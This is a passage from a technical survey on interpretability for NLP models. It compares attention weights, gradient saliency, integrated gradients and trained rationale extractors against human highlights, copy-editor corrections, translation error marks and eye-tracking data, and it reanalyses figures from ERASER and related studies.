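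Their solution is to treat the attention weights, and the scaling factor in LayerNorm, as constants while computing the gradient. In the one-head model this removes the term with $s_j$ and leaves $\alpha_j u_j$, or (0, 0.6, −0.1). These scores add up to 0.5 and are unaffected by the shift that distorted gradient × input. However, they no longer reflect the competition for attention, so "It" gets a score of zero even though deleting it changes the output more than deleting any other word.

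## Agreement with words highlighted by annotators

The formulas show why attention and gradients can rank words differently, but not which ranking people would find more reasonable. To find out, researchers usually compare both rankings with highlights, the words that annotators mark as evidence for a text's label. The results depend heavily on the annotators' instructions and on how researchers turned the gradient into a score.

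### How annotators make highlights

DeYoung and colleagues took most of ERASER's highlights from earlier projects, whose annotators had been given different tasks. *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) sorts such datasets by whether people marked words, snippets or whole sentences. The shares in the last column come from the training texts.

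| Dataset | What the model decides | Unit | Tokens per document | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome | Snippet | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a Wikipedia article | Snippet | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | Snippet | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | Sentence | 327 | 20.0% |
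| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question is right | Sentence | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers fits a commonsense question | Snippet | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | Word | 16 | 27.3% |

Whether annotators mark individual words or whole sentences can by itself change a score a great deal. Suppose a 50-word text contains one ten-word evidence sentence, and a method ranks that sentence's three decisive words first and scatters its other seven evenly through the rest of the ranking. If the annotators marked only the three decisive words, the AUPRC is 1. If they marked the whole sentence, the same ranking gets 0.50, because words like "the" and "of" now count as evidence and the method ranks them too low.

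Annotators also differ in how much evidence they mark. One passage may be enough to justify a label, and the original highlights in several of these datasets may not cover all the evidence. A method then loses precision when it finds good evidence that nobody marked. To reduce this problem, DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the texts. Two freelancers marked 200 film reviews, spending about five minutes on each. Four medical professionals marked 125 trial reports, each of which took half an hour and cost 13 dollars. In the validation data, the marked share of the text was 7.5% for film reviews under the original instructions and 19.1% with exhaustive marking, compared with 1.4% and 4.5% for trial reports.

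In e-SNLI, the annotators' instructions depended on the sentence pair's label. When the second sentence (the hypothesis) followed from the first (the premise), annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise. For a contradiction, they had to mark words in both sentences, and for a neutral pair, they were allowed to mark words only in the hypothesis. A method that gives a high score to a premise word in a neutral pair therefore loses points even if the model relied on that word.

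Wang and colleagues think highlights should be enough to support the label, contain nothing superfluous, and cover all the evidence. They judged that none of twelve existing datasets met all three conditions. For their own benchmark, language students marked the evidence and grouped it into sets, each of which had to support the label by itself. Senior annotators then scored the sets, sent weak ones back for correction, and discarded any that still fell short after three rounds.

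### How far annotators agree

Simply counting the tokens on which two people agree makes agreement look too good. If two people each marked a random 1.3% of a trial report, they would agree on about 97% of its tokens, because both would leave almost everything unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

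$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

On CoS-E, where people mark about 27% of the tokens, chance agreement is roughly 61%, so a kappa of 0.62 corresponds to agreement on about 85% of the tokens.

| Dataset | Kappa | Token F1 | Annotators per text | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 3 | 199 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.71 | 0.80 | 2 | 96 |
| FEVER | 0.85 | 0.87 | 2 | 24 |
| MultiRC | 0.73 | 0.75 | 2 | 99 |
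| CoS-E | 0.62 | 0.65 | 2 | 100 |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 0.80 | 3 | 9,807 |

DeYoung and colleagues call this agreement substantial or better, but some of their figures overstate it. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote. The effect seems large for Movie Reviews, where only two people annotated each review. Individual annotators had a recall of 0.989 against the majority but a precision of only 0.693. Recall would be this close to 1 if a word counted only when both people marked it. In that case, 0.693 is the share of one person's words that the other also marked, and the F1 between the two people would be nearer 0.69 than 0.80.

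The high FEVER figure is based on 24 texts, and Evidence Inference has no figure because only one professional marked each report. These figures are not an upper limit for AUPRC, because they compare two sets of words, while AUPRC scores a complete ranking.

### Attention against gradients in ERASER

Later papers often cite ERASER's early comparison as evidence that attention agrees better with people. For five of the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues passed the text through BERT and then through an LSTM, a recurrent network that here read the sequence token by token in both directions. A single attention layer on top combined the LSTM's outputs into one vector for the classifier. The LSTM let them encode texts longer than BERT's 512-token limit in pieces. The table gives the AUPRC of each score.

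| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Random scores | Attention minus gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.259 | 0.032 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.244 | 0.003 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.186 | 0.020 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.594 | 0.021 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.357 | −0.021 |

Attention beats the gradient on four datasets, but two of these results mean little. On FEVER, both methods score below the random baseline, so neither identified the evidence. On CoS-E, attention barely beats random scores and the gradient falls below them. The CoS-E classifier chose the right answer less than half the time, so many of its scores explain a wrong answer, while the annotators marked evidence for the right one. The remaining results favour attention on Movie Reviews and MultiRC and the gradient on e-SNLI, all by small amounts and without margins of error.

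LIME scored higher than both attention weights and gradient saliency on FEVER (0.291) and e-SNLI (0.513), but lower than both on the other three datasets.

The attention weights in this comparison also come from an added layer rather than from BERT itself. The layer produces one weight per token, and the classifier receives the weighted average directly, with no other heads and no skip connection in between. If these weights match the annotators' highlights better than gradients do, that is therefore only weak evidence about the [CLS] attention in a fine-tuned BERT. In this respect the model more closely resembles the older recurrent networks on which the dispute over attention began.

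### Two large gaps that ties could explain

The same table in ERASER contains two far larger gaps. Attention scored 0.506 and the gradient 0.016 on Evidence Inference, and 0.525 and 0.072 on BoolQ. These texts were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues instead used GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every context. The classifiers were poor, with an F1 of 0.43 on Evidence Inference, which has three labels, and 0.47 on BoolQ, which has two. The gradient did about as well as random scores, and deleting the words with the most attention hardly changed the predictions. Models this poor are unlikely to have learned to attend to the right passages.

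Tied scores could produce figures like these. Suppose the attention layer gives every token in a text exactly the same weight. Sweeping a threshold over the scores then gives only one real point on the precision-recall curve, where all the tokens come in at once. Recall is 1 and precision is $p$, the share of marked tokens. Software commonly adds a starting point at recall 0 and precision 1. If it joins the two points with a straight line, the area is

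$$\mathrm{AUPRC} = \frac{1 + p}{2}.$$

The random baselines of 0.014 and 0.074 are reasonable estimates of $p$ in such long texts. Using them for $p$ gives an AUPRC of 0.507 for Evidence Inference and 0.537 for BoolQ, close to attention's scores of 0.506 and 0.525. If the software joined the points on the curve with steps instead of straight lines, the same ties would give an AUPRC of $p$, no better than random.

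This calculation uses published figures and doesn't establish what happened. The match is very close for Evidence Inference but looser for BoolQ, where the shares of the training and validation texts that annotators marked give values between 0.533 and 0.536. The BoolQ result would fit if the weights were tied in about 98% of the texts and ranked the words randomly in the rest. The explanation also requires exact ties, perhaps from rounding, because tiny random differences between the weights would break them and bring the AUPRC back down to about $p$. The paper doesn't state which rule it used to calculate the area, so settling the question would require checking the benchmark's code.

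Complete ties can't explain the results with BERT. On FEVER, they would give about 0.60, while attention scored 0.235. However, attention's average lead across all seven datasets comes almost entirely from two models without BERT, and possibly from a quirk in the calculation.

### How the choice of gradient score changes the result

ERASER used only one gradient score. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared several on a fine-tuned BERT without an LSTM on top. It reports mean average precision, which is the AUPRC of each text, computed with the step rule and averaged over texts. The datasets were e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, and each figure is an average over five training runs.

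| Score | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.615 | 0.188 | 0.726 |
| Gradient × input, length of the product vector | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Gradient × input, mean of the product vector | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Occlusion (blanking out one token at a time) | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| Shapley sampling (a token's average effect over many random deletions) | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
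| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

Both versions of gradient × input multiply each of the 768 components of a token's gradient by the matching component of its embedding. Scoring tokens by the length of the resulting vector gives the best agreement with annotators on all three datasets. Using the mean of its components instead gives much worse agreement, barely better than random scores on e-SNLI and the tweets.

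Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. This explanation can't be quite right, because the mean of the 768 products is the ordinary dot product divided by 768, and dividing every token's score by the same number doesn't change the ranking. A likelier cause is that large positive and negative products within one token cancel in the mean but not in the length. The mean also has a sign, so a token with a large negative total goes to the bottom of the ranking.

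The sign of gradient × input should improve agreement with annotators. They mark evidence for the correct label, and the study computed its scores for that label, so words that count against the label should rank low. The poor result suggests that the sign is often unreliable in a model as deep as BERT.

Agreement with the annotators' highlights depended on what the model had learned. Atanasova and colleagues repeated the test on untrained BERT models with random weights. The best gradient score dropped from 0.624 to 0.254 on e-SNLI, and on all three datasets it was no better than random scores.

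The paper concludes that gradient methods are the best overall, based on an average of five properties, including agreement with people and faithfulness. A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of dataset and model type. On e-SNLI, Shapley sampling needed about 330 times as much computation as gradients. The study didn't test attention, so it doesn't show whether gradients beat it.

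In Atanasova and colleagues' study, the choice between the gradient's length and its mean changes agreement on e-SNLI by 0.27, while attention and the gradient never differ by more than 0.032 in ERASER's experiments with BERT. The result of comparing the two methods may therefore depend more on which gradient score is used than on the difference between attention and gradients. But raw figures from the two papers aren't comparable, even on the same reviews. Random scores reach 0.259 in ERASER and only 0.079 in the other study, because Atanasova and colleagues used the original, sparser highlights.

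### [CLS] attention against integrated gradients

Wang and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa base and large, averaged the last layer's [CLS] attention over the heads, and compared it with integrated gradients, using an all-zeros baseline and 300 steps for the latter. The tasks were sentiment analysis, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and finding the answer to a question in a passage, each in English and Chinese. The rationale was the top $k$ tokens, with $k$ based on the average share of tokens that people marked in that dataset. The table gives token F1 as a percentage.

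| Task | Share marked | Attention, base | Integrated gradients, base | Attention, large | Integrated gradients, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English sentiment | 20.1 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| English question pairs | 50.4 | 66.5 | 52.9 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| English reading | 10.4 | 22.6 | 42.1 | 26.6 | 18.0 |
| Chinese sentiment | 27.6 | 25.7 | 35.2 | 30.7 | 37.9 |
| Chinese question pairs | 66.6 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
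| Chinese reading | 9.8 | 28.5 | 34.0 | 28.5 | 25.2 |

Integrated gradients agree with the annotators' highlights better than attention does in eight of the twelve comparisons. The four comparisons on reading score each passage token by its average attention to the words of the question, instead of using [CLS] attention, because the task has no single label. In the other eight, [CLS] attention does better only in the two on English question pairs.

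The paper gives no random baseline, but the share of tokens that annotators marked provides a rough one, since a random rationale of the same size would have an F1 of about that share. (The estimate is less reliable for sentiment, where some texts have several sets of highlights and the score counts the best match.) On English question pairs, integrated gradients score only two or three points above this baseline, so attention beat a method that was itself close to chance. On Chinese question pairs, attention's F1 of 68 is at chance, because annotators marked two-thirds of the tokens.

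Wang and colleagues suggest that attention does well on sentence-pair tasks because the links between the two sentences matter more there. The English figures fit this explanation, but in Chinese, integrated gradients score higher than attention on the same task with the same kind of model. The ranking on the reading task depends on model size. Attention scores below integrated gradients in both languages with the base model and above them in both with the large one. In English, most of this reversal comes from integrated gradients, whose score falls from 42.1 to 18.0. LIME, which Wang and colleagues ran only on the sentiment and question-pair tasks, beat both methods in seven of the eight comparisons on those tasks.

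Some of the disagreement with annotators may again come from the models' mistakes, since the annotators marked evidence for the correct label. The two models classified only about 60% of the Chinese sentiment texts correctly, although they had reached 95% accuracy on the test set that came with their training data.

Even when a model predicts correctly, it may use words that people would not mark. When Wang and colleagues gave RoBERTa-base only the highlighted words from the English sentiment texts, its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 92.4%. But when they removed those words and kept the rest, the model was still right 70.6% of the time. Either the annotators missed some of the evidence or the model picks up cues that people don't regard as evidence. Wang and colleagues warn that texts with words removed differ from normal input, and they consider how to judge the quality of highlights an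 open question.

### Extractors trained for the purpose

Attention weights and gradients come from a classifier trained only to predict labels, but a model can also be trained to produce rationales. ERASER included one that learned from human highlights, in which one BERT selects evidence sentences and a second BERT classifies the text from those sentences alone. Its token F1 on FEVER was 0.81, not far below the 0.87 that people reached. On film reviews, where people marked shorter snippets, selecting whole sentences gave only 0.15. Models that learned rationales from labels alone were unstable, and the one in ERASER scored zero on five of the seven datasets.

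*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) reports much better results without training on highlights. In a single pass, its model outputs a label and, for each class, a mask that gives every token a value between 0 and 1. Training uses the mask to make two altered copies of the text, the first with the embeddings of low-valued tokens moved towards a blank embedding and the second with those of high-valued tokens moved instead. The same model classifies both copies, and training adjusts the mask so that the first copy still gets the correct label and the second does not. The classifier learns only from the unaltered text, so it can't adapt its predictions to the masks.

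The mask also favours unbroken passages. For each token $i$ the model predicts a strength $w_i$ and a reach $\sigma_i$, and the mask value of token $j$ is

$$m_j = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i \exp\big(-d(i,j)^2/\sigma_i\big)\Big),$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the two tokens. A token with a large strength therefore raises the values of its neighbours as well.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on film reviews, with the exhaustive highlights from ERASER, and on abstracts from invasion biology, which they classified by the hypothesis each paper addresses. These are the AUPRC figures for their extractor and some of its rivals:

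| Method | Film reviews | Biology abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.316 | 0.220 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.376 | 0.315 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.442 | 0.309 |
| MaRC (optimises a mask for each text separately) | 0.428 | 0.366 |
| Network trained to imitate MaRC | 0.565 | 0.431 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß's extractor | 0.567 | 0.445 |
| Model trained on human highlights | 0.670 | 0.557 |

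On a scale where random scores are 0% and the model trained on highlights is 100%, integrated gradients reach 17% on the reviews and 28% on the abstracts, while the new extractor reaches 71% and 67%. Brinner and Zarrieß tested neither attention nor a plain gradient, so the size of the extractor's lead over those two is unknown. Integrated gradients may not be the strongest alternative that takes little compute, because the results of Atanasova and colleagues varied a lot from one gradient score to another.

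Part of the lead comes from the shape of the rationales. People tend to mark runs of words, while integrated gradients pick out scattered tokens. On the film reviews, integrated gradients score 0.009 for overlap between whole spans, and the new extractor scores 0.195. Shape doesn't explain the whole lead, because MaRC uses the same smoothing and reaches only 0.428 on the reviews, whereas a network trained to imitate MaRC's rationales reaches 0.565. Brinner and Zarrieß think that learning from many texts averages out the oddities that arise when a method fits a mask to one text at a time.

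The extractor is slower to train but needs only one pass to label a new text and mark its rationale. It still depends partly on human highlights, because Brinner and Zarrieß chose which training checkpoint to keep partly by how well the masks agreed with highlights in the validation data. Someone without highlights would have to choose another way and might get a weaker extractor.

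## Agreement with corrections, translation-error marks and eye movements

Highlights may not show which words led to a label, and better instructions can't fix this. In most of ERASER's datasets, one person chose the label and another marked the words. Stevens and Su object that the second person may mark words that played no part in the first person's decision. Even people who explain their own decisions have to reconstruct them afterwards.

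People also leave evidence while doing the task itself. A copy editor who changes "descripted" to "described" shows which word was wrong, and a translator who repairs a machine translation shows which words needed repair. An eye tracker records how long a reader looks at each word, something readers hardly control. These traces can mislead, because an editor may delete a phrase to follow a journal's house style, a translator may change a correct word to fit a corrected one next to it, and a reader may look at a word longer because it is long.

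### Copy editors' corrections

Stevens and Su took their corrections from AESW, a dataset of sentences from 9,919 Springer journal articles edited by native English speakers at the firm VTeX. The classifier has to predict which sentences the editors changed. The task is hard, and BERT reached an F1 of only 0.67 on the test set, compared with 0.63 for the best entry in the original competition.

Some corrections make poor rationales. If an editor changes a verb to agree with its subject, a reader needs to see both words to know what was wrong. Stevens and Su therefore kept only two kinds of edit from the validation set: 1,321 spelling corrections and 6,741 edits that only deleted text. In one deletion, the editor cut "must note that we" from a sentence beginning "However, we must note that we still have no means". The filter leaves out corrections like "short" to "shortcut", where the original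 is a real word in the wrong place.

Stevens and Su fine-tuned each model on the labels alone, without showing it which words the editors had changed. Every sentence in this test needs editing, so there can be no false positives, and recall can be calculated from F1. BERT's F1 of 82.1 on spelling errors corresponds to a recall of about 70%, and its F1 of 74.0 on deletions to about 59%. They scored the rationales for all the sentences, including those the classifier got wrong. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the words the editors corrected.

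| Edits | Model | [CLS] attention, last layer | Gradient × input, unsigned | Gradient × input, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | BERT | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.407 |
| Spelling errors | RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.675 | 0.310 |
| Spelling errors | SciBERT | 0.739 | 0.670 | 0.475 |
| Deletions | BERT | 0.561 | 0.306 | 0.189 |
| Deletions | RoBERTa | 0.598 | 0.321 | 0.168 |
| Deletions | SciBERT | 0.501 | 0.322 | 0.226 |

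Attention agrees best with the editors in every row, and its lead is much larger than the few hundredths that separated it from the gradient in ERASER's experiments with BERT. The paper gives no random baseline, but if one word is wrong, a random ordering would score 0.18 on average in a sentence of 20 words and 0.13 in a sentence of 30. It would score lower still when the editor deleted several words. The signed gradient score may therefore be no better than chance on deletions, though the other two scores are clearly better than chance.

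Summing attention over word pieces boosts the scores of split words, but this can't explain all of attention's lead over unsigned gradient × input. The lead is larger on deletions than on spelling errors for all three models (0.26 versus 0.14 for BERT), even though editors mostly delete ordinary words such as "we" and "note", which the tokenizer leaves whole.

Stevens and Su tested only one gradient score, gradient × input, with and without its sign. They did not test the gradient norm, integrated gradients, or the length of the gradient × input vector, which did best in Atanasova and colleagues' experiments. The result is good evidence that last-layer [CLS] attention beats gradient × input on the edits, but much weaker evidence about gradients in general.

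### An unreliable sign

Taking the magnitude of gradient × input raises BERT's score on spelling errors from 0.407 to 0.701. The paper's appendix shows that the misspelled word ranks first less often when the sign is kept. Among the spelling errors that BERT caught, the misspelled word had the largest unsigned score in 61.5% of the sentences but the largest signed score in only 32.2%.

In at least 29% of these sentences, the misspelling had the largest magnitude but a negative sign, since a word with the largest magnitude and a positive sign would also come first in the signed ranking. This assumes that Stevens and Su took the magnitude of the word's total rather than of each piece. In those sentences, gradient × input marked the misspelling as the strongest evidence against "needs editing", which BERT had correctly predicted. When the misspelling had the largest magnitude, its sign was wrong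 nearly half the time for BERT and about 60% of the time for RoBERTa.

This result is about what chance would give, and the arbitrary zero point of gradient × input may partly explain it. Stevens and Su note that their result differs from earlier work by Han and colleagues, in which the signed version did better.

### When the classifier misses the error

BERT classified about 30% of the misspelled sentences as correct, but in 60% of those, the misspelled word still received the most [CLS] attention. A tool that displayed this word as the rationale for "no edit needed" would highlight the same word the editor corrected, but a misspelling makes no sense as a reason for that label.

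SciBERT behaved differently, and produced the only case in which attention came last:

| Spelling errors | Attention | Unsigned gradient × input | Signed gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, caught | 0.895 | 0.730 | 0.401 |
| BERT, missed | 0.717 | 0.635 | 0.422 |
| SciBERT, caught | 0.830 | 0.698 | 0.467 |
| SciBERT, missed | 0.442 | 0.575 | 0.501 |

SciBERT missed about 310 of the 1,321 spelling errors. In those sentences, attention ranked the misspelled word first only 15% of the time, compared with 71% when SciBERT caught the error. Attention may have done worse here because it reflected the prediction better, since the model classified the sentence as correct and the misspelling received little of its final attention. Measuring agreement with editors can't show whether this explanation is right. On the deletions that SciBERT missed, attention again did better than both gradient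 scores.

Stevens and Su also compared BERT's confidence on sentences it classified correctly. Its confidence was 11.7% higher on spelling errors and 11.9% higher on deletions when the editor's words received the most attention. Stevens and Su take this as a sign that BERT classifies edits much as people do, but concede that sentences that are easy to classify may also have rationales that are easy to find.

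### Results by layer

The last layer isn't equally good for every model. Stevens and Su examined the attention weights from each layer and found that the early layers located spelling errors better than deletions. They had expected this because a misspelling can often be recognised from the word alone. SciBERT's earlier layers attended strongly to spelling errors, so its last-layer figure may understate how well its attention can locate them.

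BERT's agreement with the editors dipped at layer 11 for both kinds of edit, which Stevens and Su attribute to heavy attention to full stops. Jain and colleagues took their attention scores from this layer, the second-to-last. Two reasonable ways of reading BERT's attention can therefore give noticeably different results on the same sentences, although leaving punctuation out of the ranking might remove much of the difference.

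### An AUPRC column that runs backwards

The appendix also reports AUPRC, which reverses the order of the methods under mean reciprocal rank. On BERT's spelling errors, attention has the lowest AUPRC (0.115) and signed gradient × input the highest (0.332), so by this measure attention agreed least with the editors.

The column can't contain AUPRC in its usual sense. If the only misspelled word in a sentence has rank $r$, recall jumps from 0 to 1 at a precision of $1/r$, so the area under the step curve is $1/r$, the reciprocal rank. The column should therefore match the mean reciprocal ranks, starting with 0.841 for BERT's attention. Joining the points with straight lines wouldn't explain the figure either. Attention ranked the misspelled word first in 75.6% of the sentences, and each of those has an area of 1 under either rule, so the average must be at least 0.756.

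The figures do follow a pattern. In all 27 rows on spelling errors, the reported AUPRC lies within 0.02 of half the share of sentences in which the misspelled word did not come first. Here are four of them:

| Row | Misspelling ranked first | Half the remaining share | Reported AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention | 0.756 | 0.122 | 0.115 |
| BERT, unsigned gradient × input | 0.579 | 0.211 | 0.201 |
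| BERT, signed gradient × input | 0.325 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| SciBERT, attention, missed errors | 0.152 | 0.424 | 0.415 |

Swapping the two axes of the curve would produce this pattern. Suppose the program puts precision on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical one, and sorts the points by precision. If the misspelled word comes first, precision is 1 at every point, so the curve has no width and the area is 0. If the word comes lower, recall goes from 0 at a precision of 0 up to 1 at a precision of $1/r$, then back down to 0 at the conventional starting point, where precision is 1. These points form a triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 1, and its area is

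$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1r \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \left(1 - \tfrac1r\right) \cdot 1 = \tfrac12,$$

whatever the rank. The average would then be half the share of sentences in which the word didn't come first.

This is a reconstruction from published figures, and only the released code can confirm it. If it is right, lower is better in this column, which then supports attention as the other two metrics do. That would fit Stevens and Su's statement that their main observations hold for every metric. Either way, these AUPRC figures are not comparable with those from ERASER or any other study.

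### Error marks in machine translation

A second source of evidence is quality estimation, which means predicting how good a machine translation is without a human translation for comparison. The model reads the source sentence and the translation together and outputs a single score. If the score is low, the rationale should consist of the badly translated words. These are harder to find than misspellings, because a word like "Austria" is valid and is only wrong if the source sentence has "Austrians".

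Researchers have used two kinds of error marks as the reference. For the first, a professional translator corrects the machine's output (post-editing), a program aligns the two versions, and every word without a match counts as an error. For the second, people rate a translation and mark its errors in the same sitting. Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) collected the second kind for a competition, described in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*. Annotators rated each translation on a scale and, unless they thought it perfect, highlighted the words that explained their rating.

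One of their Romanian sentences shows how far the two references can differ. The machine produced "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", and the translator changed it to "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians". Because the translator also moved the date to the front, the alignment program counted every word of the machine's version as an error. All three annotators marked "withdrawal", two marked "Austria" and "in", and one marked "20" and "August", so a majority vote leaves three words.

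Over the whole Romanian–English test set, the post-edits mark 22% of the translated words and the annotators 13%. The shares for Estonian–English are 26% and 18%. Post-edits are therefore a less precise guide to which words were wrong, although they are a more direct record of someone doing a job. The annotators' marks are also imperfect, as their agreement on the translated words (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.45 for Estonian–English to 0.67 for Romanian–English.

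### Attention and integrated gradients at the same depth

Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2022), in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, compared attention with integrated gradients on post-edited translations into English. They doubted that gradients with respect to the input embeddings could find translation errors, since an embedding carries no information about the source sentence. So they computed integrated gradients with respect to the network's hidden vectors instead, using an all-zeros baseline. Both scores in the table come from layer 10 of 12 in XLM-R-base, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and the attention weights are averaged over the heads.

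The table gives average precision (AUPRC by the step rule) and the share of translations in which the highest-scoring word was an error. It covers translations that people rated below 70 out of 100.

| Source language | Measure | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | Average precision | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Romanian | Top word is an error | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
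| Estonian | Average precision | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Estonian | Top word is an error | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Nepali | Average precision | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Nepali | Top word is an error | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

On average precision, attention leads by 0.01 for two languages and trails by 0.06 for the third. For the top word alone, integrated gradients are better in all three languages, by a wide margin in Estonian. Someone who wants to show a user the single most suspicious word should therefore prefer integrated gradients, while someone who wants a ranking of the whole translation has little reason to choose either. (The Nepali figures look high because two-thirds of the words in those translations count as errors.)

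In a preprint of the same paper, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) repeated the test on every translation with at least one error. They also tested a second model, trained to predict the amount of post-editing instead of people's ratings. The additional results are just as close. Over all nine combinations of language and set-up, attention has the higher average precision in four, integrated gradients in two, and they tie in three. Integrated gradients do better on the top word in eight combinations and tie in the other.

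Attention does not have the large lead here that it had on the scientific sentences. The two studies differ in task, model and gradient score, so it's hard to isolate one cause, but depth may be a factor. Stevens and Su compared attention from the last layer with a gradient taken at the word embeddings, whereas Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras compared both scores at the same depth. The preprint found that integrated gradients located errors best at layers 9 to 11. The drawback of using deeper layers is that the score then belongs to a vector that already mixes information from many words, which is the same objection that people raise against attention.

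A score can also locate errors partly by favouring rare words. When the model predicted low quality, the words with the highest scores in the later layers were the rarest in the translation system's training data. When it predicted high quality, they were the most frequent. Rare words are presumably more likely to be mistranslated, so the model and the annotators may both single them out even if the model has not detected the error itself.

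### Picking one head out of 384

Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021), in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, tested many more scores. They examined all 384 attention heads of XLM-R-large (24 layers of 16 heads) separately. Their model predicts from the average of all token vectors instead of from [CLS], so they scored each token by the average attention it received from all tokens. The table gives the average precision for translated words, with post-edits as the reference.

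| Score | Romanian–English | Estonian–English |
|---|---|---|
| Attention × length of the value vector, best head | 0.743 | 0.648 |
| Attention, best head | 0.719 | 0.621 |
| Gradient × attention output, best layer | 0.675 | 0.598 |
| Gradient × hidden vector, best layer | 0.539 | 0.484 |
| Integrated gradients, best layer | 0.515 | 0.465 |
| Replacing one word at a time with a mask | 0.475 | 0.449 |
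| LIME | 0.458 | 0.430 |

Attention does much better than integrated gradients here, and multiplying it by the length of the value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues suggested, helps a little more. But Treviso and colleagues chose the best of 384 heads on the same data they used for these comparisons, while for the gradient scores they had only a couple of dozen layers to choose from. They also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct word. For Romanian–English, the best head reaches an AUC of 0.79, but the average of all the heads in its layer reaches only 0.74, below the 0.76 of the gradient × attention output.

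The choice of head was not purely chance, since the same head, number 3 in layer 18, also gave the best plain attention score for translated words in Estonian. But picking it required translations with known errors. Without such translations, a user would have to average the heads or guess, and on these figures the best gradient score would then do slightly better than attention for Romanian.

The poor performance of integrated gradients is puzzling because they nearly matched attention at a similar depth in the work of Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras. Treviso and colleagues scaled each token's gradient to unit length and then summed its components. This discards the gradient's magnitude but keeps the sign, which may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different models and selected their sentences differently.

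### Results of the shared task

The competition itself supplies a test on new data. Treviso and colleagues entered an average of several attention × length scores from different models. Another team, HeyTUDa, entered a combination of gradient-based scores. Neither trained on word-level error marks. These are the average precision figures for translated words, with the annotators' majority vote as the reference:

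| Languages | Attention entry | Gradient entry | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Romanian–English | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Russian–German | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| German–Chinese | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The gradient entry trails by about 0.2 or more in every row and barely beats random scores for the last two language pairs, for which the teams had no training data. Both teams' predicted scores for Romanian had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings, so a better underlying model doesn't explain the Romanian result. The organisers suspect that HeyTUDa's gradients failed because the team computed them with respect to the embedding layer. That would fit the near-tie between attention and integrated gradients at layer 10. Depth can't be the only factor, though, because Treviso and colleagues' gradient × hidden vector did poorly even at its best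 layer.

The competition did not cleanly compare attention with gradients, because the teams used different models and Treviso and colleagues chose their heads using known errors in the validation data. Another team, Gringham, did not explain a trained quality model. It looked for translated words with no close counterpart in the source sentence, and scored 0.71 for Estonian–English and 0.73 for Romanian–English, not far behind the attention entry. A method can therefore agree well with people's error marks without providing any information about how a quality model arrived at its score.

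The overall winning entry, from NICT-Kyoto, also took its word scores from attention weights, but the team had trained those weights on artificial error labels. It scored 0.83 for Russian–German, compared with 0.58 for the attention entry without such training.

### Eye movements

Eye movements are the least deliberate of these traces. A reader's eyes rest briefly on one word (a fixation), then jump to another, sometimes backwards. Dwell time is the total time they spend on a word. A long dwell time suggests that the word took more processing, possibly because it matters to the reader's task, or because it is rare, long or unexpected. Dwell time is therefore not a rationale in the sense of a set of words that supports a label.

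*A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (2022) compared eye tracking, annotators' marks and models' word scores as ways to identify the words that convey a text's style. The three differed substantially. Of the eye-tracking measures, dwell time overlapped most with both the annotators and the models. Eye tracking and the models also shared some words that the annotators didn't mark, and the study suggests that language models may share some automatic aspects of reading that people don't report when asked.

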